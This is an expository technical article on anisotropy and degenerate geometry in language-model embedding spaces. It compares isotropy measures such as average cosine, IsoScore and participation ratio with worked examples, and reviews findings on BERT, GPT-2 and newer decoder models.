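# Anisotropy and degenerate geometry in contextual embedding spaces

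## Contextual embeddings and how they are compared

A neural language model computes a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in a text. The vector is an ordered list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together or point in similar directions, and much research on language models relies on comparing embeddings.

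A set of embeddings is isotropic if it covers all directions evenly, and anisotropic if it does not. The embeddings inside language models are anisotropic in several ways that are easy to confuse. They may have a non-zero mean, which shifts the whole set to one side of the origin. Their variance may lie mostly in a few directions. One or a few coordinates may also hold values so large that they dominate the comparison of any two vectors. Researchers call the geometry degenerate when the vectors occupy only a small part of the available space.

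### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. Layer 0 refers to the starting vectors, which the surrounding words have not yet influenced.

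*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the feedforward part works on one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. For example, if a token's vector enters the layer as (1, 0, 2), attention adds (0.5, 1, 0), and the feedforward part adds (0, −1, 0.5), then the vector leaves as (1.5, 0, 2.5). This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add, a large value that an early layer writes into one coordinate tends to stay there until a later layer cancels it.

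Layer normalization keeps each vector's coordinates in a manageable range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) becomes roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The weights and biases differ between coordinates but are the same for every token, so training can make one coordinate large throughout a text. Some transformers normalize the residual stream itself after each addition, while others normalize only the copy that the next part reads.

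Studies of embedding geometry often use three older models, all much smaller than the systems of 2026. ELMo (2018), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and has two layers above its input. BERT (2018), from Google, is a transformer in which a token's vector can depend on the text to either side. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The smallest version of GPT-2 (2019), from OpenAI, has the same dimensions, but in GPT-2 a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

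A contextual embedding is the vector a model computes for a word at a given layer in a given text, so it depends on the word's context. Earlier methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have the same vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) illustrates contextualization with "dog" in two sentences, one about a panda dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. If a model gives "dog" the same vector in both, it has not contextualized the word at all. The more the two vectors differ, the more the model has contextualized the word, so the choice of how to measure the difference is important.

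### Comparing two vectors, and describing many

The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which is 5 for both u and v. The dot product grows with the length of the vectors. If u doubles to (6, 8), its dot product with v doubles to 48, although u still points the same way.

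Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Between u and v it is √(1 + 1), about 1.41. Between (6, 8) and v it is about 5.39, so distance also depends on the vectors' lengths.

Cosine similarity removes length by dividing it out:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_dv_d}{|u|\,|v|}$$

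Here d is the number of coordinates, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. For u and v the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and doubling u doesn't change it. Dividing each product in the numerator by both lengths gives one coordinate's contribution to the cosine, which is 0.48 for each coordinate in this example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use this breakdown to find which coordinates contribute most to a cosine.

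A set of embeddings can be described by its mean vector, the average in each coordinate. For example, the vectors (8, 2), (4, −2), (7, −1) and (5, 1) have mean (6, 0). This common offset makes them look alike: even the least similar pair, (8, 2) and (4, −2), has a cosine of 0.76. After the mean is subtracted, those two vectors become (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a cosine of −1. Subtracting the mean changes the point from which angles are measured, but not the positions of the four points relative to one another.

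The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean. After subtraction the four vectors are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 in each coordinate. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5, and the positive sign means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

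$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The first is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those before it. In the example, the first component runs along (1, 1) with a variance of 4 and the second along (1, −1) with a variance of 1. The first component carries 80% of the total variance, even though the two coordinates have equal variances. Concentrated variance is therefore different from an outlier coordinate, because variance can be concentrated in one direction without being concentrated in any single coordinate.

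### Reading embeddings by similarity and by probe

One of the two main ways researchers get information out of embeddings is to compute similarities and compare them with something else. Timkey and van Schijndel list many uses for cosine and Euclidean distance, including matching human judgments of word similarity, comparing models with brain activity, tracking how word meanings shift, detecting social bias, and scoring generated text. These measures are appealing because they need no training. The formula is fixed in advance and weights every coordinate equally, without adjusting for differences in scale.

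The other way is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from the embedding while the language model stays frozen. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token is a noun, learns a weight vector w and a number b from labelled examples, and predicts "noun" whenever w·h + b is positive, where h is the embedding. With w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and h = (3, 1), the sum is 1.5, so the probe predicts "noun". The premise, as Ethayarajh puts it, is that if a simple linear model can predict a linguistic property accurately, the representations must already encode it. A probe can learn to give an unhelpful coordinate a small weight, which cosine similarity cannot do.

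### Isotropy in static embeddings

Isotropy entered the study of word vectors as an assumption in a derivation. Researchers had noticed that the dot product of two static embeddings approximates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur near each other than their separate frequencies would predict. There was no good theory of why vectors with only 300 or so coordinates should achieve this. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, proposed one. In their model a "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly through the space as the text goes on, and the probability of word w at any moment is proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Turning this into a true probability requires dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary:

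$$Z_c = \sum_w \exp(c\cdot v_w)$$

In general, the sum Z_c depends on the topic c, which blocks the calculation. But if the word vectors have no preferred direction, Z_c is nearly the same for almost every topic. Treating it as a constant then gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′/d.

Arora and colleagues also checked the assumption by training vectors on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and drawing 1,000 random directions for c. They found that Z_c was mostly within 10% of its average. Vectors from GloVe and CBOW, one of the two word2vec algorithms, behaved similarly. They therefore presented isotropy as an empirical finding as well as an assumption.

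This check can easily miss a direction that all the word vectors share. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction (the typical cosine is about 1/√300, or 0.06), so even a thousand random draws will hardly ever land near the shared one. The formal condition can also hold despite such a direction, because it requires Z_c to be constant only for almost all directions.

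Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram word vectors have a favoured direction. Skip-gram, the other word2vec algorithm, trains two vectors for each word: a word vector, which users keep, and a context vector, which they normally discard. For each pair of neighbouring words, training moves the word vector of one towards the context vector of the other, and away from the context vectors of several randomly drawn words, the negative samples. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-coordinate vectors on a Wikipedia corpus, took 400 words from four frequency bands and computed the dot product of each with the mean vector, which was large and positive in every case. The word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and the context vectors pointed the opposite way.

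The cone, the most conspicuous feature of the skip-gram space, is caused by negative sampling and has little to do with language. At the start of training all dot products are near zero, and each negative sample pushes a word's vector away about as strongly as the one real neighbour pulls it closer. With five negative samples, the total push is about five times the pull, so the word and context vectors separate before they can be arranged by meaning. When Mimno and Thompson varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten runs at each value, the vectors' alignment with their mean grew as the number rose. Window size and vector size mattered much less. GloVe, which uses no negative samples, showed no such cone, and its frequent and rare words tended to fall on opposite sides of the mean direction.

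The vectors' lopsided arrangement also did little harm. After Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean, the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one benchmark and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. They left open why the harm was so small, but warned users to take the arrangement into account when interpreting relationships between vectors.

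Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined six sets of static English word vectors, including word2vec, GloVe and vectors from Arora and colleagues' model, and found that every set had a non-zero mean. The mean was longest relative to the vectors in a skip-gram set, where its length was 1.25 and the average vector length was 2.32. For Arora and colleagues' vectors, these lengths were 0.70 and 2.27.

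Removing the mean did not make the vectors isotropic. Principal component analysis of the centred vectors showed that variance fell almost exponentially over the first components and then levelled out, so about 10 of the 300 directions had much more variance than the rest. The top two correlated with word frequency, so two words could score as similar partly because both were common or both were rare. Mu and Viswanath proposed removing the mean and the few directions with the most variance, a procedure they named all-but-the-top.

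Mu and Viswanath also measured isotropy more strictly, as the smallest value of Z_c divided by the largest, with 1 as the perfect score. Instead of random directions for c, they used the eigenvectors of the word-vector matrix, which are the directions in which the vectors are most and least spread out. Word2vec scored 0.7 and GloVe 0.065, although GloVe had been among the sets that looked most uniform under random directions. Part of the gap arises because the GloVe vectors are about four times as long and the exponential magnifies length. Mu and Viswanath saw their observations as contradicting the postulate of Arora and colleagues. They then revised the theory so that the link to PMI still holds approximately if the word vectors are isotropic only around a point away from the origin and within a lower-dimensional subspace.

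### Why the geometry matters to an interpreter

Two embeddings can have a high cosine just because they share one large coordinate. For example, (1, 2, 20) and (−1, −2, 20) point in opposite directions on their first two coordinates, but their cosine is 0.98 because the third coordinate dominates the dot product. If every embedding in the set has a value near 20 there, nearly every pair will have a similarly high cosine, so the score carries almost no information about either word and is poor evidence that the model represents them alike.

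Cosine similarity between static embeddings draws on the whole vector, even though these embeddings have offsets and dominant directions. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine of random word pairs into contributions from each coordinate and found that no coordinate of word2vec or GloVe contributed much more than a tenth. When they deleted the five largest contributors and recomputed the similarities, the new scores still explained 99% of the variance in the old ones for word2vec and 93% for GloVe. A similarity score must at least draw on the whole vector before it can be treated as evidence about meaning, and for a contextual model this has to be measured.

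## What it means for an embedding space to be anisotropic

Two contextual embeddings drawn at random from the same layer usually have a high cosine similarity, even when the words are unrelated. Ethayarajh measured this similarity in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, trace the debate over isotropy to this result and to Mu and Viswanath's earlier work on static vectors.

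### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh took his sentences from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, because they use the same words in different sentences. He left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts. He ran the sentences through the three models and kept the vectors from every layer, including layer 0. For each layer, he sampled 1,000 word vectors and used them to estimate the average cosine between randomly chosen words. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0.

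In GPT-2 the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, where the vectors for any two words point in almost the same direction. BERT and ELMo also had higher averages in their upper layers, although BERT's penultimate layer was much more anisotropic than its final one. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters without using context or position, had an average near 0.

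Ethayarajh described the word vectors of a layer as forming a narrow cone, all pointing roughly the same way. Almost every later layer was more anisotropic than the input layer of the same model, so he suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualization, or at least a by-product of it. His data fit this only loosely, because the input layers of BERT and GPT-2 already had average cosine similarities above 0 and, as he acknowledged, skip-gram vectors also form a cone even though they involve no context.

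### What an average cosine measures

Write x̂ for the vector x divided by its length, so that x̂ has length 1 and keeps only the direction of x. The cosine of x and y is then the dot product x̂·ŷ. If x and y are independent draws from the same cloud of vectors, the expected cosine is

$$E[\cos(x,y)] = E[\hat x\cdot\hat y] = E[\hat x]\cdot E[\hat y] = |m|^2,\qquad m = E[\hat x]$$

The second step uses independence, and the last step holds because x and y have the same distribution. The average cosine is therefore the squared length of the mean unit vector m. It can't be negative, and it is 0 exactly when the unit vectors average to zero.

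The length of m is also the average cosine between a single vector and the direction of m. At an average cosine of 0.6 between pairs of vectors, as in the middle layers of GPT-2, |m| is 0.77, an angle of about 39 degrees from the axis of the cone. This cone is not especially narrow by everyday standards, but it is remarkable in 768 dimensions, where a random vector typically lies within a few degrees of perpendicular to any fixed direction. At an average pairwise cosine of 0.99, the angle shrinks to about 6 degrees.

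The average cosine depends only on |m|, so clouds with different shapes can have the same average cosine. Here m is the mean of the unit vectors, which can differ from the mean of the embeddings themselves. For example, the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1, −1 and 3 have a mean of 0, but as unit vectors they become −1, −1, −1 and 1, with a mean of −0.5 and an average cosine of 0.25. A few very long vectors on one side can therefore bring the mean of the embeddings to 0 even when most of the vectors point the other way. If the cloud is symmetric around its mean, subtracting the mean brings the average cosine to 0.

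### Offset, concentrated variance and outlier coordinates

Anisotropy can take the form of a common offset, concentrated variance or an outlier coordinate, whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the other coordinates. An offset and concentrated variance can each occur without the other, as two artificial point clouds show.

The first cloud is a sphere moved away from the origin. Each vector has 768 coordinates, as in base BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and is the sum of a fixed mean vector μ and noise drawn independently for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose every coordinate of μ is 3, so that |μ|² = 9 × 768 = 6,912. Because the noise in two vectors is independent, their expected dot product is also 6,912. The expected squared length of each vector is 6,912 + 768 = 7,680. The cosine between two vectors is therefore about 6,912/7,680 =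 0.9, although the vectors vary equally in every direction around their mean.

The second cloud has its mean at the origin, with 99% of its variance along one line and the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other 767 directions. If it is also Gaussian, x and −x are equally likely, so the unit vectors cancel and the average cosine is 0. By that measure the cloud is perfectly isotropic, even though it is almost a line. Most individual cosines are close to 1 or −1, in equal numbers, so they cancel in the average. Squaring the cosines before averaging prevents this and gives about 0.78 for this cloud, compared with 1/768, or 0.0013, for an even sphere around the origin.

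A coordinate with an extreme mean produces an offset, and one with an extreme variance produces concentrated variance, but an offset or concentrated variance can also occur without an outlier coordinate. In the shifted sphere, all 768 coordinates share the offset equally. Moving the whole offset into one coordinate, so that μ = (83.1, 0, …, 0), creates an outlier coordinate but leaves the length of the mean vector and the average cosine of 0.9 unchanged. The two versions differ only by a rotation, which changes no cosine, distance or variance along a principal component, so a score built only from those quantities cannot detect an outlier coordinate. The difference matters for any operation that works coordinate by coordinate, such as layer normalization.

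Real offsets can be very uneven across dimensions. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mean vector of GPT-2 embeddings on WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia text, has entries ranging from −32.36 to 198.19. An entry of 198 adds as much to the squared length of the mean as more than 4,000 entries of 3 would.

### Scores for isotropy

Researchers use several scores, and each responds to a different mix of these properties. The average cosine over M random pairs is

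$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(x_i,y_i)$$

Rudman and colleagues report one minus its absolute value, so that 1 stands for isotropy and 0 for anisotropy.

The partition-function score is Mu and Viswanath's ratio for static vectors, applied to contextual embeddings:

$$I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_x \exp(c\cdot x)$$

Here x runs over the embeddings, and c over the eigenvectors that Mu and Viswanath used, scaled to length 1. Both an offset and concentrated variance lower the score. The score also depends on the overall scale, as it did for the long GloVe vectors. The near-line cloud scores about 0.61 if its total variance is 1, but multiplying every coordinate by 28 lowers the score to practically 0 without changing the cloud's shape.

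The remaining scores depend only on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves them unchanged. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}$$

If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, this gives (kλ)²/(kλ²) = k, so it works as a count of the directions in use. A second count is the number of principal components needed for a fixed share of the variance, usually 98%:

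$$n_{98} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}\ge 0.98\Big\}$$

IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues proposed, starts from the same eigenvalues. Their procedure rescales the list of eigenvalues to length √d and measures its distance from the list (1, 1, …, 1), which represents a perfectly even cloud. Dividing by the largest distance possible gives an "isotropy defect" δ between 0 and 1, and the final score is

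$$\iota = \frac{(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d))^2-d}{d(d-1)}$$

This formula is simpler than it looks. Both lists have length √d, so their squared distance is 2d − 2√d·(Σλ)/√(Σλ²). Inserting this into the definition of δ turns the expression d − δ²(d − √d) into √d·(Σλ)/√(Σλ²), and its square divided by d is the participation ratio. IsoScore is therefore

$$\iota = \frac{PR-1}{d-1}$$

which is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rudman and colleagues' own numbers agree. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 3 and 1, the participation ratio is 16/10 = 1.6, and their method estimated 1.61 dimensions from a sample.

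The table compares the scores on four clouds, each with 768 coordinates and a total variance of 768, assuming very large samples. The last cloud has half its variance along one direction and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 767.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Partition score | Participation ratio | Components for 98% | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sphere around the origin | 0 | 1 | 768 | 753 | 1 |
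| Even sphere with an offset | 0.9 | about 0 | 768 | 753 | 1 |
| Centred, 99% of variance on one line | 0 | about 0 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| Centred, 50% of variance on one line | 0 | about 0 | 4.0 | 738 | 0.004 |

In the bottom row, the participation ratio and the 98% count differ widely, though both are based on variance. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest one dominates it, while the 98% count depends mainly on the many small ones. Rudman and colleagues interpret IsoScore as roughly the fraction of dimensions that a cloud uses evenly. By that reading, the bottom cloud uses about 4 of its 768 dimensions, even though 767 directions together carry half of its variance. A low IsoScore is therefore good evidence of a dominant direction, but the other directions may still carry much of the variance.

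Ethayarajh also used a variance-based baseline, the share of variance that the first principal component explains among randomly chosen words. His definition uses the singular values of the matrix of word vectors without subtracting the mean. For the sphere with an offset, it would give (6,912 + 1)/7,680, or 0.90, although each direction holds only 1/768 of the variance around the mean. So this baseline also mixes the offset with the spread.

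The participation ratio needs a much larger sample than the average cosine. For a perfectly even cloud in d dimensions, the participation ratio estimated from N points is close to d/(1 + d/N). With 768 dimensions, the estimate is about 434 from 1,000 points and 762 from 100,000 points. The average cosine is a mean of numbers between −1 and 1, so its standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03.

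### Does a mean-agnostic score replace the average cosine?

Rudman and colleagues argued that none of the older scores measures isotropy. They defined a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, so isotropy does not depend on the mean. They used this definition to derive six properties that a score should have, and they tested five scores on artificial point clouds of known shape. The five were IsoScore, the average cosine, the partition score, the share of variance in the first few principal components, and an estimate of intrinsic dimensionality, which is the dimension of the possibly curved surface on which the points lie.

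To test the effect of the mean, they drew 100,000 points from an isotropic 10-dimensional Gaussian and moved the mean of every coordinate from 0 to 20. The average cosine and the partition score changed, and the other three scores did not. To test the effect of scale, they raised the variance of an isotropic 5-dimensional Gaussian from 1 to 25. The average cosine failed this test too, falling from about 0.9 to about 0.26, but only because they had set the mean of each coordinate to 3. With a mean of 0, it would have stayed at 0.

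The tests of shape used centred clouds. In one, Rudman and colleagues stretched a 10-dimensional Gaussian along one coordinate until its variance there was 75 times that of the others. In another, they let only the first k of 25 coordinates vary, for every k from 1 to 25. The average cosine did not reflect either change. The intrinsic-dimensionality estimate did not reflect stretching either, and stayed at 2.0 for a two-dimensional Gaussian however elongated it was.

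Rotating a correlated two-dimensional cloud by 120 degrees changed the partition score from 0.445 to 0.673. Rotation does not change the true minimum and maximum over all directions, but the usual shortcut of checking only the eigenvectors depends on the orientation. The last test mixed 1,000 points on a line with up to 150,000 points from a sphere and checked whether each score followed the proportions of the mixture. The average cosine passed only the rotation test, and IsoScore passed all six tests.

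IsoScore's perfect record on these tests is unsurprising, because Rudman and colleagues built it on the same definition from which they derived the tests. The results do show what the average cosine misses. But Ethayarajh used a different definition, in which isotropic vectors are spread uniformly in direction from the origin. A cloud with an offset fails that definition no matter how even its covariance is. The average cosine tests Ethayarajh's definition incompletely, since it gives the near-line cloud an isotropic score, and IsoScore tests the evenness of the covariance instead.

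The right measure of anisotropy depends on how the embeddings will be used. For cosine comparisons of raw embeddings, the offset of the mean from the origin matters, because IsoScore can be 1 even when every pair has a cosine of 0.9. The offset doesn't affect Euclidean distances, so for those the spread of the variance matters. Neither score identifies the coordinates responsible for the anisotropy.

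The distinction changes how to read Ethayarajh's trend with depth. Rudman and colleagues computed all five scores on WikiText-2 for the layers of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer, and for GPT and GPT-2 it corresponded to no more than about one evenly used dimension. IsoScore did not fall significantly from early to late layers. A rising average cosine with a flat IsoScore would mean that the vectors move further from the origin, relative to their spread, without their variance becoming more concentrated.

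Rudman and colleagues also found much lower average cosines than earlier studies had. They used 250,000 pairs and attributed the gap to noise in samples as small as 1,000 pairs. The standard error for 1,000 pairs is about 0.03, so noise is unlikely to explain a large gap. Differences in the text or in how the studies extracted the vectors seem more plausible explanations, although Rudman and colleagues did not test them.

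### Clusters inside the cloud

A single score describes the whole cloud of vectors, but the vectors may form groups within it. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) agreed that most embeddings of models such as BERT fall within a narrow cone, but argued that isotropy still exists from another perspective. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces) in the space. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) describes this finding as local isotropy and suggests that transformers may therefore already be able to use the full capacity of their embedding space.

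A set of vectors can look anisotropic even when each cluster within it is isotropic. Suppose a 768-dimensional cloud consists of two spherical clusters of equal size, each with variance 1 in every direction, centred 10 units to either side of the origin. The whole cloud has a variance of 101 along the line that joins the centres and 1 in every other direction, which gives a participation ratio of about 69 and an IsoScore of about 0.09. The low score is entirely due to the distance between the clusters.

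*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports a test on real embeddings. It groups them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, then subtracts each group's mean and measures isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper attributes the disagreement to their use of cosine similarity to measure isotropy. This is a serious objection if the cosines come from centred clusters, because subtracting the mean brings the average cosine to about 0 for almost any shape, including a line.

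The same study found that clusters do not necessarily share their dominant directions, so the principal components of the whole cloud can describe a given cluster poorly. Earlier work had found separate areas for word types such as verbs and punctuation, for entities such as nationalities and dates, and even for individual word senses.

Mickus and Attieh go further and argue that strict isotropy, as IsoScore assesses it, requires the absence of clusters. This holds when there are few clusters relative to the number of dimensions. The centres of k clusters span at most k − 1 directions, so the distances between them add variance only in those directions. But with enough clusters in the right places, the variance can be equal in every direction. For example, four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance along both axes of the plane and an IsoScore of 1. Mickus and Attieh's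 claim is still a reasonable guide for a few hundred clusters in a space with several thousand dimensions.

Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, grouped the tokens of an English web corpus by position, length, part of speech and grammatical role, and followed the geometry of each group through the layers of BERT and GPT-2. They found that BERT's embeddings were more isotropic and had more effective dimensions than GPT-2's, and they attribute GPT-2's stronger anisotropy to a compact cluster of tokens at the start of sentences. In both models, longer tokens, open-class words such as nouns and verbs, and predicates with several dependents spread over more dimensions than short function words did.

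A small group of this kind can dominate the variance without changing the average cosine much. Suppose 95% of the tokens are spread evenly around the origin in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in each direction, and the other 5% form an equally round cluster 200 units away. The distance between the groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 200² = 1,900 of variance along one line, 71% of the total. The participation ratio drops to about 2, but the average cosine stays near 0.0025 because the cluster contains only 5% of the tokens.

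The compact sentence-initial cluster can account for concentrated variance in GPT-2, but the narrow cone that Ethayarajh found must involve most of the tokens. Even if 5% of the tokens all pointed in exactly the same direction, the other 95% would still need an average cosine of about 0.58 among themselves for the average over all tokens to reach 0.6.

### Levels in recent models

The cone persists in much newer and larger models than the three Ethayarajh studied. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured 21 base models from five families, all decoder transformers like GPT-2, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. They used 1,012 sentences in ten languages, pooled 10,000 tokens from each language, and drew 5,000 random pairs per layer from the pool.

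The average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the 21 models, each measured at the layer where its languages appeared to share the most structure. These layers were chosen for cross-lingual comparison, but every model's average cosine also exceeded 0.85 somewhere in the middle layers. In four of the five families it rose quickly after the input, stayed on a long plateau and dropped sharply in the last two layers. XGLM-4.5B was an exception, dipping to 0.57 in the middle of the network. The late drop differs from GPT-2 in Ethayarajh's data, where the average cosine was highest in the final layer.

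Holmström and colleagues also reported the number of components needed for 98% of the variance. Their software never keeps fewer than two components, so a 2 in the table means two or fewer.

| Model | Coordinates | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
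| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of coordinates and the same average cosine, but OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 components and Qwen3-8B needs at most 2. OPT-6.7B resembles the sphere with an offset. Qwen3-8B has both a large offset and extremely concentrated variance, with a participation ratio of at most about 2.1. A few tokens with very long vectors could produce this combination by dominating the variance while the other tokens determine the average cosine.

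These levels seem to conflict with a result from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026). In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, they found that larger models suffer less from what they call embedding condensation, in which the cosines between token embeddings concentrate near 1. They compared small and large models from the GPT-2, Qwen and BLOOM families on 100 passages of Wikipedia text. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosines drifted towards 1 with depth, while in GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B they stayed moderate or declined after an initial rise.

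Liu and colleagues compare tokens from the same passage, whereas Holmström and colleagues compare tokens drawn from a pool of unrelated sentences and languages. Tokens from one passage can share a direction that reflects the passage itself. For passages of equal length, the within-passage average cosine equals the average over all the passages pooled together plus the mean squared distance between each passage's mean unit vector and the overall one, so it can never be smaller. Liu and colleagues also include each token's cosine with itself, which is always 1, but this barely changes the average in a passage of a thousand tokens.

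The summary statistic differs even more. Liu and colleagues average the cosines in each layer and compute the rank correlation between those averages and layer depth. This measures whether the cosines keep rising through the network, regardless of how high they are. Suppose the layer averages are 0.2, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 in one model, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in another. The rank correlation is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the second counts as more condensed, although its vectors are much less aligned. A larger model can therefore have a lower condensation score and a higher average cosine. In Holmström and colleagues' data, the smallest BLOOM model has a lower average cosine than the other BLOOM model in the table.

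The trend that Liu and colleagues found may still be real. They trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, varying only the feedforward width, and the larger models again condensed less. All four had the same embedding dimension, so a larger embedding space cannot explain that result.

The number of coordinates may well contribute to differences in cosine similarity between released models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues calculated how a cosine changes when the embedding grows from GPT-2's 768 coordinates to GPT2-xl's 1,600. If the new coordinates repeat old ones, the cosine stays the same. If they are random noise with variance 1 and the original vectors have length 1, it shrinks more than 800-fold, because the noise is far longer than the vectors. If the original coordinates are about as large as the noise, the same formula roughly halves the cosine, from 0.9 to about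 0.43.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler statistic, the average cosine over the last few layers, which is closer to the measures used by Ethayarajh and by Holmström and colleagues. Larger models had lower averages here too, but the pattern was less pronounced.

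## Self-similarity and the claim that contextuality rises with depth

Ethayarajh measured the average cosine of random pairs to study how much a word's vector depends on its context and whether that dependence grows from layer to layer. He concluded that upper layers give words more context-specific vectors than lower layers. Researchers still repeat this conclusion without qualification, for example in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026). The conclusion depends on three measures of contextuality and on how Ethayarajh corrected them for anisotropy.

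### Three measures and their baselines

Suppose a word w occurs in n different sentences, and let x₁, …, xₙ be its vectors in one layer. The self-similarity of the word is the average cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

If "dog" occurs three times and the pairwise cosines between its vectors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its self-similarity is 0.8. A layer that ignored context would give every occurrence the same vector, so the self-similarity would be 1.

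Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence. If y₁, …, yₙ are their vectors and ȳ is the mean of those vectors, then

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar y,y_i)$$

Ethayarajh compared self-similarity with intra-sentence similarity to find out how a model makes words context-specific. If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model contextualizes words mostly by making the vectors in a sentence more similar to one another. If both are low, each word's vector differs from its vectors in other contexts and from those of its neighbours.

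Maximum explainable variance (MEV) concerns a single word again. Ethayarajh put the word's n vectors into an occurrence matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and defined

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The number σ₁² is the largest sum of squared dot products that the vectors can have with a single unit vector. Ethayarajh interprets the ratio as the share of variance that the first principal component explains, and as an upper bound on how well one static vector could replace all the word's contextual vectors. A value of 1 would mean a perfect replacement.

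These measures can be interpreted only relative to the similarity of unrelated words. A self-similarity of 0.95 indicates little contextualization in an isotropic space. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words, which suggests strong contextualization. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure, separately for each layer. For self-similarity and intra-sentence similarity, the baseline B is the layer's average cosine between random words, so adjusted self-similarity is SelfSim(w) − B. For MEV, the baseline is the same ratio computed for randomly chosen words.

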